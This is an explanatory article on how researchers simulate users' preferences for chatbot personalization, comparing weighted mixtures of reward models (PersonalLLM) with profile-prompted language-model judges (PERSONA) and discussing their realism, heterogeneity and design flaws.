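# Simulating users' preferences with mixtures of reward models or with written profiles

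## What are simulated preference users, and why are they built?

A simulated preference user, or simulated user for short, is a program that picks which of a language model's responses a hypothetical person would prefer. Researchers use simulated users in place of people when they develop personalization methods, which adapt a chatbot's replies to each person. Kirk, Liu and colleagues write in *PRISM-X* (2026) that researchers typically test these methods on simulated users, and Zhang, Liu and August report in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) that most evaluations in the field rely on synthetic data.

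Suppose someone types "I'm struggling with a loss" to a chatbot. One possible reply begins "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength", and another begins "Remember that healing takes time". *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses this pair to illustrate a difference in values between two groups of users. Both replies are kind and competent, but Ana, who is devout, might want the spiritual one, while Ben, who has no religion, might find it presumptuous and want the secular one. If the chatbot gives them both the same reply, it will disappoint one of them.

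### From choices to scores

If Ana reads both replies and picks the spiritual one, her choice produces a preference pair, which is two responses to one prompt and a record of which one a user preferred. Developers collect many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a single score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built their reward model by adding an output layer that produces one number to a language model. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write text that scored highly. The reward model stood in for the people who had made the choices, and it could score any amount of text that none of them had read.

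The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Training starts with recorded choices and adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible.

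A general-purpose language model can also compare responses without this training. The experimenter gives it the prompt, the candidate replies and an instruction, such as to pick the more helpful reply, and it answers in words. Researchers call a model used this way a language-model judge. Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide which of two responses better fitted a named value, such as a secular outlook. Its answers matched their own labels 80 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the language and the value. Training fixes a reward model's scores, but an experimenter can give a judge a new standard by changing the instruction, which can include a description of a person.

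### Why a standard reward model averages over people

The score r(x, A) does not depend on who is reading. Suppose that 70 people in 100 choose the secular reply and 30 choose the spiritual one. The best-fitting reward model scores the secular reply 0.85 higher, because that gap corresponds to a 70 percent chance of choosing it. The same gap would also fit 100 undecided people who each had a 70 percent chance of choosing the secular reply. A chatbot trained to earn the highest score will send the secular reply to everybody, including Ana.

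With more than two candidate responses, the averaging follows a voting rule called Borda count, which ranks responses by their average probability of beating the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the chooser's identity as "hidden context", meaning information that affects the choice but isn't given to the reward model. They prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by Borda count, assuming unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs.

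Borda count ranks options by how often they win comparisons, regardless of how strongly people prefer them. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80 percent of students value other content at 1 and grant information at 0.9, while the remaining 20 percent value other content at 0 and grant information at 10. Grant information has a higher average value, 2.72 against 0.8, but it loses 80 percent of comparisons, so the reward model scores it lower and the chatbot stops mentioning it.

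A personalized reward model gives different scores for different users, so r(x, A) becomes r(x, A, u), where u identifies the user. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to build one. A developer can train a separate model on each person's choices, or train one shared model that receives a user identifier along with the prompt. With a shared model, Ana's data also helps with people who resemble her. Both methods need choices labeled by user, and enough of them from each person.

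### Where real data falls short

Two collections of human judgments recur in this research. One is the PRISM dataset, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI system to behave, then held about six conversations with language models on topics they chose. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses. Any two rated replies from the same turn form a preference pair, though Kirk and colleagues advise treating gaps smaller than 5 to 10 points as ties.

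That comes to about 45 ratings per person, spread across a few topics. Dong and colleagues consider PRISM too small for modeling individual participants. For comparison, they test how well methods adapt to a new user with 30, 100 and 300 preference pairs. PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, so two of them rarely judged the same text, which makes it hard to measure how much they disagree.

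The Reddit TL;DR dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, has many choices from each worker. Hired workers read a Reddit post with two summaries and picked the better one, producing 64,832 comparisons. The released data include worker IDs, so later researchers could treat each worker as a user. Dong and colleagues keep the five most prolific workers, so their data cover only five people and one narrow task.

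The workers were also applying written criteria from Stiennon and colleagues rather than expressing personal taste. The researchers trained them to agree with the researchers' own judgments and fired the lowest performers. Even so, the workers agreed with one another only 72 percent of the time. In one contested case, a bride-to-be worries about shopping for a dress without her mother. One summary covers her situation broadly but adds a doubt she never expressed, while the other is accurate but leaves out most of the story. Four workers chose the broad summary and three the accurate one. They genuinely disagreed, but about how to weigh two of the researchers' criteria. Dong and colleagues found that each of the five prolific workers sided with the majority in 81 to 87 percent of cases, which leaves a personalized model little individual variation to learn.

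The newer Community Alignment dataset, from Zhang and colleagues, eases the shortage. It holds 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries, with many conversations from each person. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, so researchers can measure disagreement. The project also exposed a subtler gap in older datasets, because participants could not show a preference for kinds of replies they never saw. When the researchers sampled four replies to an everyday prompt from a current model, only 15 percent of the sets, on average, included a reply that leaned towards traditional values. Asking one model to write four replies with diverse values raised the figure to 60 percent.

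More data of this kind still wouldn't include ratings of the new text that personalization methods write. If a method writes a third reply for Ana, the dataset has only her opinion of the two old replies, and she left the study months ago. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, call human evaluation the gold standard but consider it impractical, or even impossible, to obtain throughout a method's development.

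Researchers can go back to the same people. For the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM's participants back after two years, and 530 of them spent an average of 52 minutes each comparing four models. At £12 an hour, their pay came to roughly £5,500. Money is probably a smaller obstacle than the need to repeat the exercise. A team still adjusting its method may want every version judged, and it cannot recall several hundred people each time. A simulated user can judge a new response within seconds.

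### Two methods and three criteria

One way to build a simulated user is to combine existing reward models into a reward-model mixture, as Zollo and colleagues did for the PersonalLLM benchmark. Each user has a weight vector, a set of non-negative numbers that sum to one and determine how much each reward model counts. The user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the models' scores.

The other way, which the PERSONA testbed uses, starts with a written profile of a person. The profile can be anything from a list of demographic facts to a life story. The experimenter gives it to a language model and asks the model to choose as that person would. A model used in this way is a profile-prompted judge.

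Simulated users can be compared on three criteria. Controllability is how precisely an experimenter can set, vary and reproduce a simulated user's preferences. Heterogeneity is how much users in a population differ in their preferences among the same responses. Realism is how closely simulated preferences match those of real people, individually or as a population.

A simulated population can do well on one criterion and fail another. If a thousand simulated users each toss a coin for every preference pair, any two of them agree about half the time, which is close to the greatest disagreement a large population can show on two-way choices. But they resemble nobody, because their choices may change when the same pair is repeated, whereas Ana would pick the spiritual reply again tomorrow. If all thousand users are instead copies of a program that always picks the spiritual reply, control is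 complete but heterogeneity is zero.

A simulation can be realistic about a population without being realistic about the individuals in it. If the coins are weighted to land on the secular reply 70 percent of the time, the population matches the 70–30 split among real people, but each coin still agrees with Ana only 30 percent of the time. Similarly, when Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each PRISM-X participant, the simulated users recovered the participants' overall ranking of the four models but predicted individual choices poorly.

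People who chose by tossing a coin would also disagree with one another, so disagreement alone is weak evidence that tastes differ. Dong and colleagues therefore separate disagreement between people from the consistency of one person over time. PRISM has a little data on both. In 40 cases, at least two participants rated exactly the same reply to the same prompt, and their scores were 35 points apart on average. Three people asked "Does God exist?", received the answer "yes", and gave it 71, 17 and 17. When one participant rated identical text twice, the scores differed by only 6 points on average. So noise in the slider ratings explains little of the gap between people. However, some people may rate everything lower, and most of the repeat ratings were of duplicates shown side by side, which makes it easy to be consistent.

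Raw agreement is awkward to interpret because some of it is luck. Two people who each answer "yes" 90 percent of the time will agree on 82 percent of questions even if neither reads them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

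Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for systematic disagreement. If the two careless "yes" people agreed on 85 percent of questions, their kappa would be only 0.17. The TL;DR workers' 72 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.44, with chance at 50 percent.

Kappa can measure two of the criteria. A low kappa between two simulated users suggests heterogeneity, and a high kappa between a simulated user and the person it represents suggests realism. The fair coins have a kappa of about 0 in both comparisons. A simulated user can be realistic with a kappa below 1, because people don't agree perfectly with each other either. When Zhang and colleagues asked three annotators whether statements about a user followed from that user's conversations, the annotators' kappa was 0.31. In a related task, people decided which facts about a user should shape a reply,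 and they agreed with one another more than any of five language models agreed with them.

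## How is a user built from a weighted mixture of reward models?

To build PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues collected prompts and had eight language models answer each one. They scored every answer with ten public reward models and gave each simulated user a random set of weights for those models. No person judged the answers, although human choices had shaped the reward models.

### From prompts to preference pairs

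Zollo and colleagues pooled 37,919 prompts from public datasets and dropped those longer than 2,400 characters, because most reward models accept only a limited amount of text. They then sampled 10,402 of the rest at random. About 78 percent of these come from two Anthropic datasets of people asking a chatbot for help, and 12 percent from Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset. The other 995 come from *RewardBench* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's benchmark for reward models.

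The aim was to find open-ended prompts, on which sensible people could want different answers, but some of the prompts don't meet that aim. One asks for five words that rhyme with "cat", and all eight responses answer it correctly. They differ in whether they open with a phrase like "Here are 5 words", how they format the list, and which rhymes they include, so a preference among them would be almost entirely about presentation.

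The eight responders were leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Older preference datasets tend to pair a good response with a clearly worse one, and nearly everyone picks the good one. Zollo and colleagues wanted eight good responses that differed in viewpoint, culture or qualities that are hard to name. They hypothesized that reward models that all score good responses above bad ones would still differ in which of eight good responses they score highest.

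Each of PersonalLLM's ten reward models scored eight responses to each of 10,402 prompts, for a total of 832,160 scores. The researchers fed the responses to the models one at a time, because many reward models give slightly different scores depending on how many texts they process together. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a complaint about such variable results from one of the ten models.

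A user's score for response y to prompt x is then

R(x, y) = Σ w_b · RM_b(x, y)

where RM_b(x, y) is the score from the b-th reward model, w_b is the user's weight on that model, and the sum runs over all ten. The user's favourite is the response with the highest total. To make a preference pair, Zollo and colleagues take the user's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses out of the eight.

Given the same two responses, these users make the same choice every time, and the best and worst of eight are usually easier to tell apart than two responses picked at random. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use the same dataset but pick two of the eight responses at random and draw the choice from the Bradley–Terry formula, so a user can choose either response when their scores are close.

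Once the scores exist, creating another user takes only ten random numbers and some multiplication. For one experiment, Zollo and colleagues generated 10,000 past users with 50 preference pairs each. These half a million pairs are nearly eight times as many as the Reddit TL;DR dataset contains. New text takes more computation because all ten reward models have to process it. In the benchmark's tests, a chatbot is given a few of a user's earlier preferences and writes a new reply, which the user's mixture then scores.

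### Reasons for the design

Zollo and colleagues wanted large populations of simulated users because a chatbot usually has little data on a new user and may have to use data from similar ones. A method that does this needs thousands of users to learn from. They also wanted the simulated users to have tastes that are hard to put into words, unlike users an experimenter defines by hand-picked features such as a liking for short answers, race or gender. They preferred not to rely on GPT-4 as a judge because it was expensive, outsiders could not inspect it, and its behaviour might change over time.

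The researchers did not aim for realism. They "do not claim" to offer "a high-fidelity depiction of human behavior", and they list the realism of their users among the benchmark's limitations. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that became the standard test for image recognition. They argue that telling 120 breeds of dog apart is not a realistic task, but that progress on ImageNet still meant progress on practical problems.

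The comparison between PersonalLLM and ImageNet is hopeful but not well supported. ImageNet earned its reputation over years, as methods that did well on it also worked elsewhere. PersonalLLM had no such record when it appeared, and a benchmark can be difficult without posing the same difficulties as real people.

### What the concentration parameter does

PersonalLLM draws the weight vectors from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for such vectors, with a single setting, the concentration parameter α. A weight vector can be generated by drawing ten independent numbers from a gamma distribution with shape α and dividing each by their total. When α is small, nearly all of the ten numbers are close to zero, and the largest makes up most of the total.

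The sum of the squared weights measures how lopsided a user is. It equals 1 when one reward model has all the weight and 0.1 when all ten have equal weight. Under the Dirichlet distribution, the expected square of each weight is (α + 1) / (10(10α + 1)), so for the ten together

expected sum of squared weights = (α + 1) / (10α + 1)

The same distribution gives the share of users who put more than half their weight on one model.

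| α | Expected sum of squared weights | Users with over half their weight on one model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 77% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 2% |

Zollo and colleagues analyse populations with Dirichlet concentration parameters of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and run their personalization experiments at 0.05. A weight vector with a sum of squares near 0.70 might have 82 percent on one model, 16 percent on a second, 2 percent on a third and almost nothing on the other seven. Just over half of the users at this setting have more than 80 percent of their weight on a single model, so most users in the benchmark have preferences close to those of one reward model, with small influences from the others.

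As α grows, every user's weights approach one tenth each, so all users end up with the same average score and the same favourites. As α shrinks, users differ more sharply, but they fall into ten groups whose members are nearly identical. Zollo and colleagues observe this clustering around the original reward models when α is too low. No value of α produces a thousand users who all differ widely from one another, because ten reward models don't provide enough variety.

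Later researchers have often chosen low values of α, which cluster users around single reward models. *PAFO* (2026), which proposes a fairer way to train personalized reward models, simulates 100 users at α = 0.001 to make them differ more, so on average about ten users nearly match each reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) simulates 2,000 users at each of α = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. At α = 0.001, a "new" user in the test set has nearly the same preferences as about 100 of the 1,000 users in the training set.

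*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three settings and labels them "very diverse", "moderately diverse" and "near uniform". The last setting, α = 0.1, is near uniform only compared with the other two, since about three users in four still have most of their weight on one reward model. Setting α = 1 would fit the label better because it makes every possible weight vector equally likely.

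Bose and colleagues also tested how α affects a standard reward model, which ignores who the user is. Trained on the choices of 1,000 simulated users, the model predicted about 86 percent of choices at α = 0.001 and 93 percent at α = 0.1. Accuracy should rise with α, because users become more alike. The 86 percent is more surprising, since each user at that setting is practically a copy of one of ten different reward models. Pairing each user's best response with the worst probably explains part of this high accuracy, because reward models may agree about which response is poor even when they disagree about which is best.

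### What a weighted sum leaves out

Suppose a chatbot has three possible replies to the person who wrote "I'm struggling with a loss". One is spiritual, one is secular, and the third mentions faith briefly before turning to practical advice. Reward model A scores them 1, 0 and 0.4, and reward model B scores them 0, 1 and 0.4.

A user with weight w on A and 1 − w on B gives the three replies scores of w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights produces a user who would choose the third reply. If both models scored it 0.6, users with w between 0.4 and 0.6 would choose it, but such users are rare at α = 0.05.

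Many people would like the third reply best. Someone who judges a reply by its worst fault would pick it, because its lowest score is 0.4 and each of the others has a 0. A weighted sum can't represent that person, since a high score on one standard always makes up for a low score on another. Adding more users built from weighted sums would not remove this limit.

Because the weights are never negative, if all ten reward models score one response above another, every possible user prefers it too. Zollo and colleagues found some signs of shared taste when they fitted a statistical model to each user's best and worst responses at α = 0.05. Users tended to favour responses with educational value and to dislike very formal ones, though by varying amounts. They found no such uniform preference for length or bullet points, which is reassuring, because reward models that all favoured long answers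 would have been a poor basis for simulating users.

Second, a user's weights stay the same for every prompt. Ana might care about religious language when she is grieving but not when she asks for a soup recipe. A mixture can reflect this only if the reward models themselves score religious language differently in the two situations.

There is still a serious case for adding scores. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) argue that a linear combination of general "reward features" can capture what an individual prefers. Their method learns the features from many people's choices, then keeps them fixed and finds a new person's coefficients from a few examples. How well this works depends on the features. Theirs come from training on choices labelled by person, so they can capture how people differ. PersonalLLM instead combines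 ten finished reward models, and developers normally train such a model to give a single overall score meant to represent everyone.

The linear form also affects which personalization methods appear to perform well. Bose and colleagues' method, LoRe, models each person as a weighted sum of shared reward functions, with non-negative weights that sum to one. PersonalLLM's users have exactly that structure, so LoRe's main assumption is true by construction on this benchmark.

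### Why score scales matter

Multiplying all of B's scores by ten gives the three replies 0, 10 and 4. Their ranking under B stays the same, so a user who relies on B alone chooses as before. But for a user with 80 percent of the weight on A, the spiritual reply gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, the secular reply gets 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the third gets 0.32 + 0.8 = 1.12. This user picks the secular reply, which B scores highest, despite having four times as much weight on A as on B. To pick the spiritual reply, the user would need more than 91 percent of the weight on A.

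A reward model's influence on a mixture therefore depends on its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. The overall level of the scores doesn't matter, since adding 5 to all of B's scores would raise every response equally and leave the gaps between responses unchanged.

Training reward models separately does not give their scores a common spread. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a wider gap between two responses' scores means a more confident prediction, so some of the difference in spread between two models may reflect how confident their predictions are. But the spread also depends on training choices. *Safe RLHF* (2023) lists the settings for three versions of a model that scores harm. The developers trained the first version, which PersonalLLM uses, without regularization, a penalty that usually keeps a model's numbers small. They added regularization for the second and third versions.

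The usual remedy is to standardize each reward model's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives them a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Lee and colleagues do this to PersonalLLM's ten scores, but they then build users with a different kind of weighting instead of drawing the weights from a Dirichlet distribution.

Standardizing also has drawbacks. If a reward model's scores vary mainly from prompt to prompt and hardly at all among the eight responses to one prompt, dividing by its overall standard deviation leaves it with almost no effect on which response wins. Standardizing within each prompt would fix that, but it would also inflate the differences between responses that the model scores almost equally. An experimenter has to decide how small to keep those differences.

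Zollo et al. and Bose et al. both describe a plain weighted sum of the reward models' scores, and neither mentions rescaling. PersonalLLM's code might still rescale the scores, so it is unclear whether the benchmark standardizes them.

If the reward models' scores are not on a common scale, the table of α values describes the users' weights but not which reward models decide their choices. A model with wide gaps between its scores would decide the choices of many users who put most of their weight on other models. The population would be less varied than its weight vectors suggest, and the effect would be worst at higher values of α, where more users split their weight.

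### The ten reward models

Zollo and colleagues chose ten models from RewardBench, all of them available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

| Hugging Face account | Reward models | Underlying language models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | oasst-rm-2-pythia-6.9b-epoch-1, oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b-epoch-2.5, reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2 | Pythia (two sizes), DeBERTa |
| weqweasdas | RM-Gemma-2B, RM-Gemma-7B, RM-Mistral-7B | Gemma (two sizes), Mistral |
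| hendrydong | Mistral-RM-for-RAFT-GSHF-v0 | Mistral |
| sfairXC | FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | Llama 3 |
| Ray2333 | reward-model-Mistral-7B-instruct-Unified-Feedback | Mistral |
| PKU-Alignment | beaver-7b-v1.0-cost | LLaMA |

Six accounts published the ten models. Two of the accounts, hendrydong and sfairXC, seem to be connected, since the hendrydong model has RAFT, a training method, in its name and Zollo and colleagues cite the RAFT paper as the source of the sfairXC model. Three of the ten models start from Mistral, two from Gemma and two from Pythia. Developers who train several reward models usually reuse their data, so their models have probably learned from many of the same human choices.

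The Dirichlet distribution treats all ten models alike, so on average OpenAssistant's three models get 30 percent of the weight and the three from weqweasdas get another 30 percent. If the models in a family score responses similarly, they act like a single model with a larger weight, and the population has fewer distinct tastes than ten models would suggest.

The reward models' training data may also overlap with PersonalLLM's prompts. Anthropic released its "helpful" data for training reward models, and it became widely used. Some of the ten reward models were probably trained on many of PersonalLLM's prompts, though with different responses.

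The way the researchers picked the models also makes them more alike. RewardBench gives a reward model a prompt with two responses and checks whether it gives the higher score to the one marked as better. Models that do well agree with the same labels, so they largely agree with one another on clear-cut cases. Zollo and colleagues expected this, which is why they looked for disagreement among eight good responses instead. But two reward models may disagree there either because they have learned different preferences or because one of them is bad at telling good responses apart. A weak reward model makes the same mistakes every time, so its errors look like stable preferences.

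The reward models are also old. OpenAssistant's date from 2023, and the newest of the ten dates from April 2024 at the earliest, when Meta released Llama 3. The stored responses come from the same period. A method developed today may produce replies very different from the text these reward models were trained on, and their scores for such replies would deserve less trust than their scores for the original eight.

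### A model of harm among the ten

The PKU-Alignment model, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, is a cost model, which estimates how harmful a response is. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes how researchers train one from the language model Alpaca-7B. The method is much like training a reward model, but uses comparisons of which response is more harmful. The researchers also label each response as safe or unsafe, and train the model to give safe responses scores below zero and unsafe ones scores above zero. A high score is therefore bad, unlike with an ordinary reward model.

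Anyone who puts this model into a mixture has to reverse the sign of its scores first. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) measures safety with a Beaver cost model and explicitly reverses the sign, reporting a cost of −4.71 as a harmlessness score of 4.71. Zollo and colleagues define their reward models as giving higher scores to better responses, but they do not mention reversing the sign for this one.

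There is indirect evidence that the sign might be right anyway. On RewardBench, the cost model picks the correct response, a refusal, for 97 percent of dangerous requests and 100 percent of offensive ones. Because the model scores harm, it could get these results only if the software treated a lower cost as a better score, so RewardBench must reverse the sign somewhere. If Zollo and colleagues ran the ten models through RewardBench's software, they may have inherited the reversal. If they ran the model directly, they would have had to reverse the sign themselves. Their description fits either possibility, so the sign remains uncertain, as does the scaling.

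The dataset stores every score, so a user of the benchmark can check whether the sign of the cost model's scores has been reversed. The prompts include 65 from a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Where some of the eight models refused such a prompt and others answered it, the cost model should rate the refusals as safer. Its stored scores for the refusals will be mostly lower than for the answers if the sign is unchanged, and mostly higher if it has been reversed.

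Using the wrong sign would have a moderate effect. At α = 0.05, about 9 percent of users have more than half their weight on the cost model. If the sign were wrong and the model's scores had a typical spread, these users would mostly favour the response it scores as most harmful. That response would rarely be dangerous, because all eight responders had safety training. But these users would disagree with everybody else for reasons that don't resemble human taste, and they would inflate any measure of the population's heterogeneity, including the comparison in which Zollo and colleagues find their users about twice as diverse as profile-prompted ones.

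Even with the right sign, the model is a strange choice as a stand-in for somebody's preferences. Zollo and colleagues say that they selected models with strong performance on RewardBench, but this one performs poorly outside the safety tests. It scores 52 to 57 percent on several sets of ordinary chat comparisons, where guessing would give 50, and 30 percent on a set of mathematical solutions. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, it prefers the helpful answer to a refusal only 28 percent of the time. It does better on its own task, with 70 percent accuracy on held-out safety data according to *Negating Negatives* (2024).

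*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) offers an explanation for the weakness. Training on comparisons requires the cost model to score one of two responses as more harmful even when both are harmless. The resulting model can also give high harm scores to innocent responses because they contain alarming terms such as "lock picking" or "unethical". The criticism comes from researchers promoting a rival cost model, but it fits the RewardBench results. It is especially relevant to PersonalLLM, where most of the eight responses to a prompt are harmless. A simulated user with nearly all its weight on this model may often rank responses by how alarming their words are.

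## How is a user built from a written profile?

A profile-prompted judge simulates a user from a written profile, which researchers often call a persona. The profile gives facts that a reward-model mixture lacks, such as age, job and religion. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) used this method in *PERSONA* to build a dataset of 1,586 profiles of imaginary Americans, 3,868 prompts and 317,200 preference pairs.

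### Building the profiles

Ordinary census tables count people by age or by income but give little information on how such facts combine in one person. Castricato and colleagues therefore used the Public Use Microdata Sample, a set of individual survey records from the US Census Bureau. They sampled characteristics from it, assembled them into profiles, and had GPT-4 remove the about 8.5 percent that were inconsistent, as a child with an income of hundreds of thousands of dollars would be.

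A real person's record should rarely contradict itself, so the contradictions suggest that the facts in a profile did not all come from one record. The filter may also have removed profiles of unusual but possible people, because it used GPT-4 to classify profiles as inconsistent.

The researchers then added scores for the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), using probabilities from an established questionnaire. They drew core values, quirks and mannerisms from a list they compiled by hand. Random combinations worked badly for more open-ended entries such as lifestyle, so GPT-4 wrote those to fit the rest of the profile. Each profile has 33 attributes, though many are left blank.

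One finished profile describes a 73-year-old woman from the Philippines, a retired manager with an income of $178,900. She is married, Christian and a Democrat, she gardens, and she uses her hands when she talks. Her extraversion is extremely high and her agreeableness is low. Another profile describes a ten-year-old girl who hums while she concentrates and whose entry for political views is "Too young to have political views".

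The girl is an odd choice of judge, because the prompts come from the adults who took part in PRISM. Castricato and colleagues started with PRISM's 8,011 opening prompts and dropped those that lacked a question mark, had fewer than five words, or were ones GPT-4 labelled uncontroversial. The length rule excludes "Does God exist?", which divided PRISM's participants sharply.

The researchers matched prompts to profiles at random. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, so a model trained on their data might learn which group raises a topic most often and adopt that group's opinions on it. Random matching prevents this, but many of the imaginary people then judge answers to questions they would never have asked.

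### How the labels arise

Each profile has 200 prompts with one preference pair per prompt, for a total of 317,200 pairs. To make a pair, GPT-4 first answers the prompt without seeing the profile. It then receives the profile, criticizes its answer from that person's point of view, and rewrites it. Castricato and colleagues assume that the person prefers the rewrite and label the pair accordingly, without having anyone compare the two responses.

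The researchers used a rewrite so that at least one answer would be an attempt to fit the user. They avoided the usual method of sampling several answers and asking which is best, because a chatbot's answers are often too alike to suit a user with unusual views.

To check the assumption, Castricato and colleagues gave GPT-4 the profiles and asked it to judge the responses, and it chose the rewrite 96 percent of the time. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, GPT-4 would disagree with about 12,700 labels. The agreement is also weaker evidence than the 96 percent suggests, because GPT-4 wrote both of the responses it judged.

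A more serious problem is that the rewrite instructions assume all 1,586 people prefer short answers. GPT-4 is told that "The demographic prefers short answers", that the person will hate long ones, and that the rewrite must be shorter than the original. If GPT-4 followed these instructions, a program that always picks the shorter response would reproduce every label without using the profile. A better check would give the judge two rewrites of similar length, one written for the person in the profile and one for someone else.

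### Rewriting compared with choosing

A judge can instead choose among the same responses for every user. Zollo and colleagues did this when they compared profiles with their reward-model mixtures. They had one of their ten reward models score the same eight stored responses for each of 500 short descriptions of people.

The two procedures record different things. For example, a short profile based on the gardener might read "a 73-year-old retired manager who gardens and votes Democrat", and the prompt might be "Should our town build homes on the old car park?" GPT-4 first writes answer A, which lists arguments on both sides. It then rewrites A for the gardener as B, which is shorter and suggests homes around a shared garden. PERSONA's procedure records that she prefers B to A.

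GPT-4 might write C, which recommends fewer planning rules, for a builder who votes Republican. The procedure would then record that he prefers C to A. The data would contain no comparison between B and C, and nobody would have asked the builder whether he would also like the shared garden.

With fixed responses, the judge compares A, B and C once for each profile. It might choose B for the gardener and C for the builder, or B for both, so the records show whether the two people disagree. It might also choose A for either of them, which the rewriting procedure cannot record because it always marks the first answer as rejected. Each of PERSONA's 3,000 main prompts is shared by about 79 profiles on average, and the dataset records all of them as rejecting GPT-4's unpersonalized answer.

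Fixed responses also have a weakness, since the gardener could not show that she wanted a garden if all three answers were balanced lists. Rewriting is therefore better for teaching a chatbot to write for different people, while fixed responses are better for measuring how much people differ. Castricato and colleagues use judges in two other tests. One removes single attributes from profiles, and the other compares the models with humans playing the same roles.

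### From one line to a life story

The shortest profiles in common use come from PersonaHub, the source of Zollo and colleagues' 500 descriptions. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) collected its billion profiles from web data in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. According to the technology news site The Decoder, their method derives some personas from web texts and then invents others related to them. They wanted to make synthetic training data more varied, for example by writing mathematics problems from many points of view, so the collection doesn't need to resemble any real population.

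A line such as "a nurse who works with children" gives an occupation and a setting. The judge has to guess the nurse's age, politics and faith, and whether she likes bullet points. Collections of profiles have since grown in both size and detail. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion records, about one for every person alive, with a common scheme of 1,290 attributes.

A list of demographic facts, like the core of a PERSONA profile, lets an experimenter match a population's mix of ages, incomes and other traits. But *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) argues that the large public datasets are too fragmented to provide complete profiles of individuals, so researchers have to combine sources or invent the missing details. The judge must also infer how being 73 or Filipino-American affects someone's taste in chatbot replies, and it may rely on stereotypes.

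People can describe themselves instead. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to write about their values, such as those they would teach their children or look for in friends. In a separate question, participants wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave. These instructions are directly relevant to the judge's task.

Self-descriptions are still an incomplete guide to a person's preferences. Honesty, hard work and empathy were common themes in PRISM, so mentioning them does little to distinguish one participant from another. Participants also rated how important various qualities were in a chatbot, and later rated how much the same qualities had mattered in a particular choice, but the two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topics, the models or the design of the task may be responsible. Whatever the cause, a judge that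 relied on participants' stated priorities would often be wrong about why they chose a response.

In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) used life stories as profiles. They prompted language models with "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 replies. They used base models, which have not yet been trained to be helpful assistants, because assistants gave short, evasive answers. In one story, the narrator remembers going to school hungry and having a mother who spent the narrator's whole allowance on roses at 29 cents a stem.

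Such a story adds a voice and a history, but it may leave out the narrator's age or education. Moon and colleagues therefore had the model answer each demographic question several times as the narrator, to estimate the probability of each answer. They scored how well a story fitted a real survey respondent by multiplying the probabilities of that respondent's traits. A story with a 0.8 chance of the right age group and a 0.5 chance of the right education would score 0.4. In the version that usually worked best, they gave each respondent the highest-scoring story, even if another respondent had the same one, and added the respondent's actual demographics to it.

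*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) extends the method with longer, interview-style stories that another model checks for consistency. *Anamnesis* (2026) combines story generation, demographic matching and surveys in one open platform. Even the most detailed of these stories are invented by a model, and the judge still has to guess how a detail such as a hungry childhood would affect which of two replies the user prefers.

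*DeepPersona* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fills in far more attributes, about 200 in a typical profile. It uses conversations between people and chatbots to build a tree of 8,496 human attributes. The program takes facts such as age and occupation from prepared tables, because a language model choosing them on its own tends to describe the majority culture. The model then infers values, makes up one to three life events, and adds other attributes one at a time to fit the profile so far.

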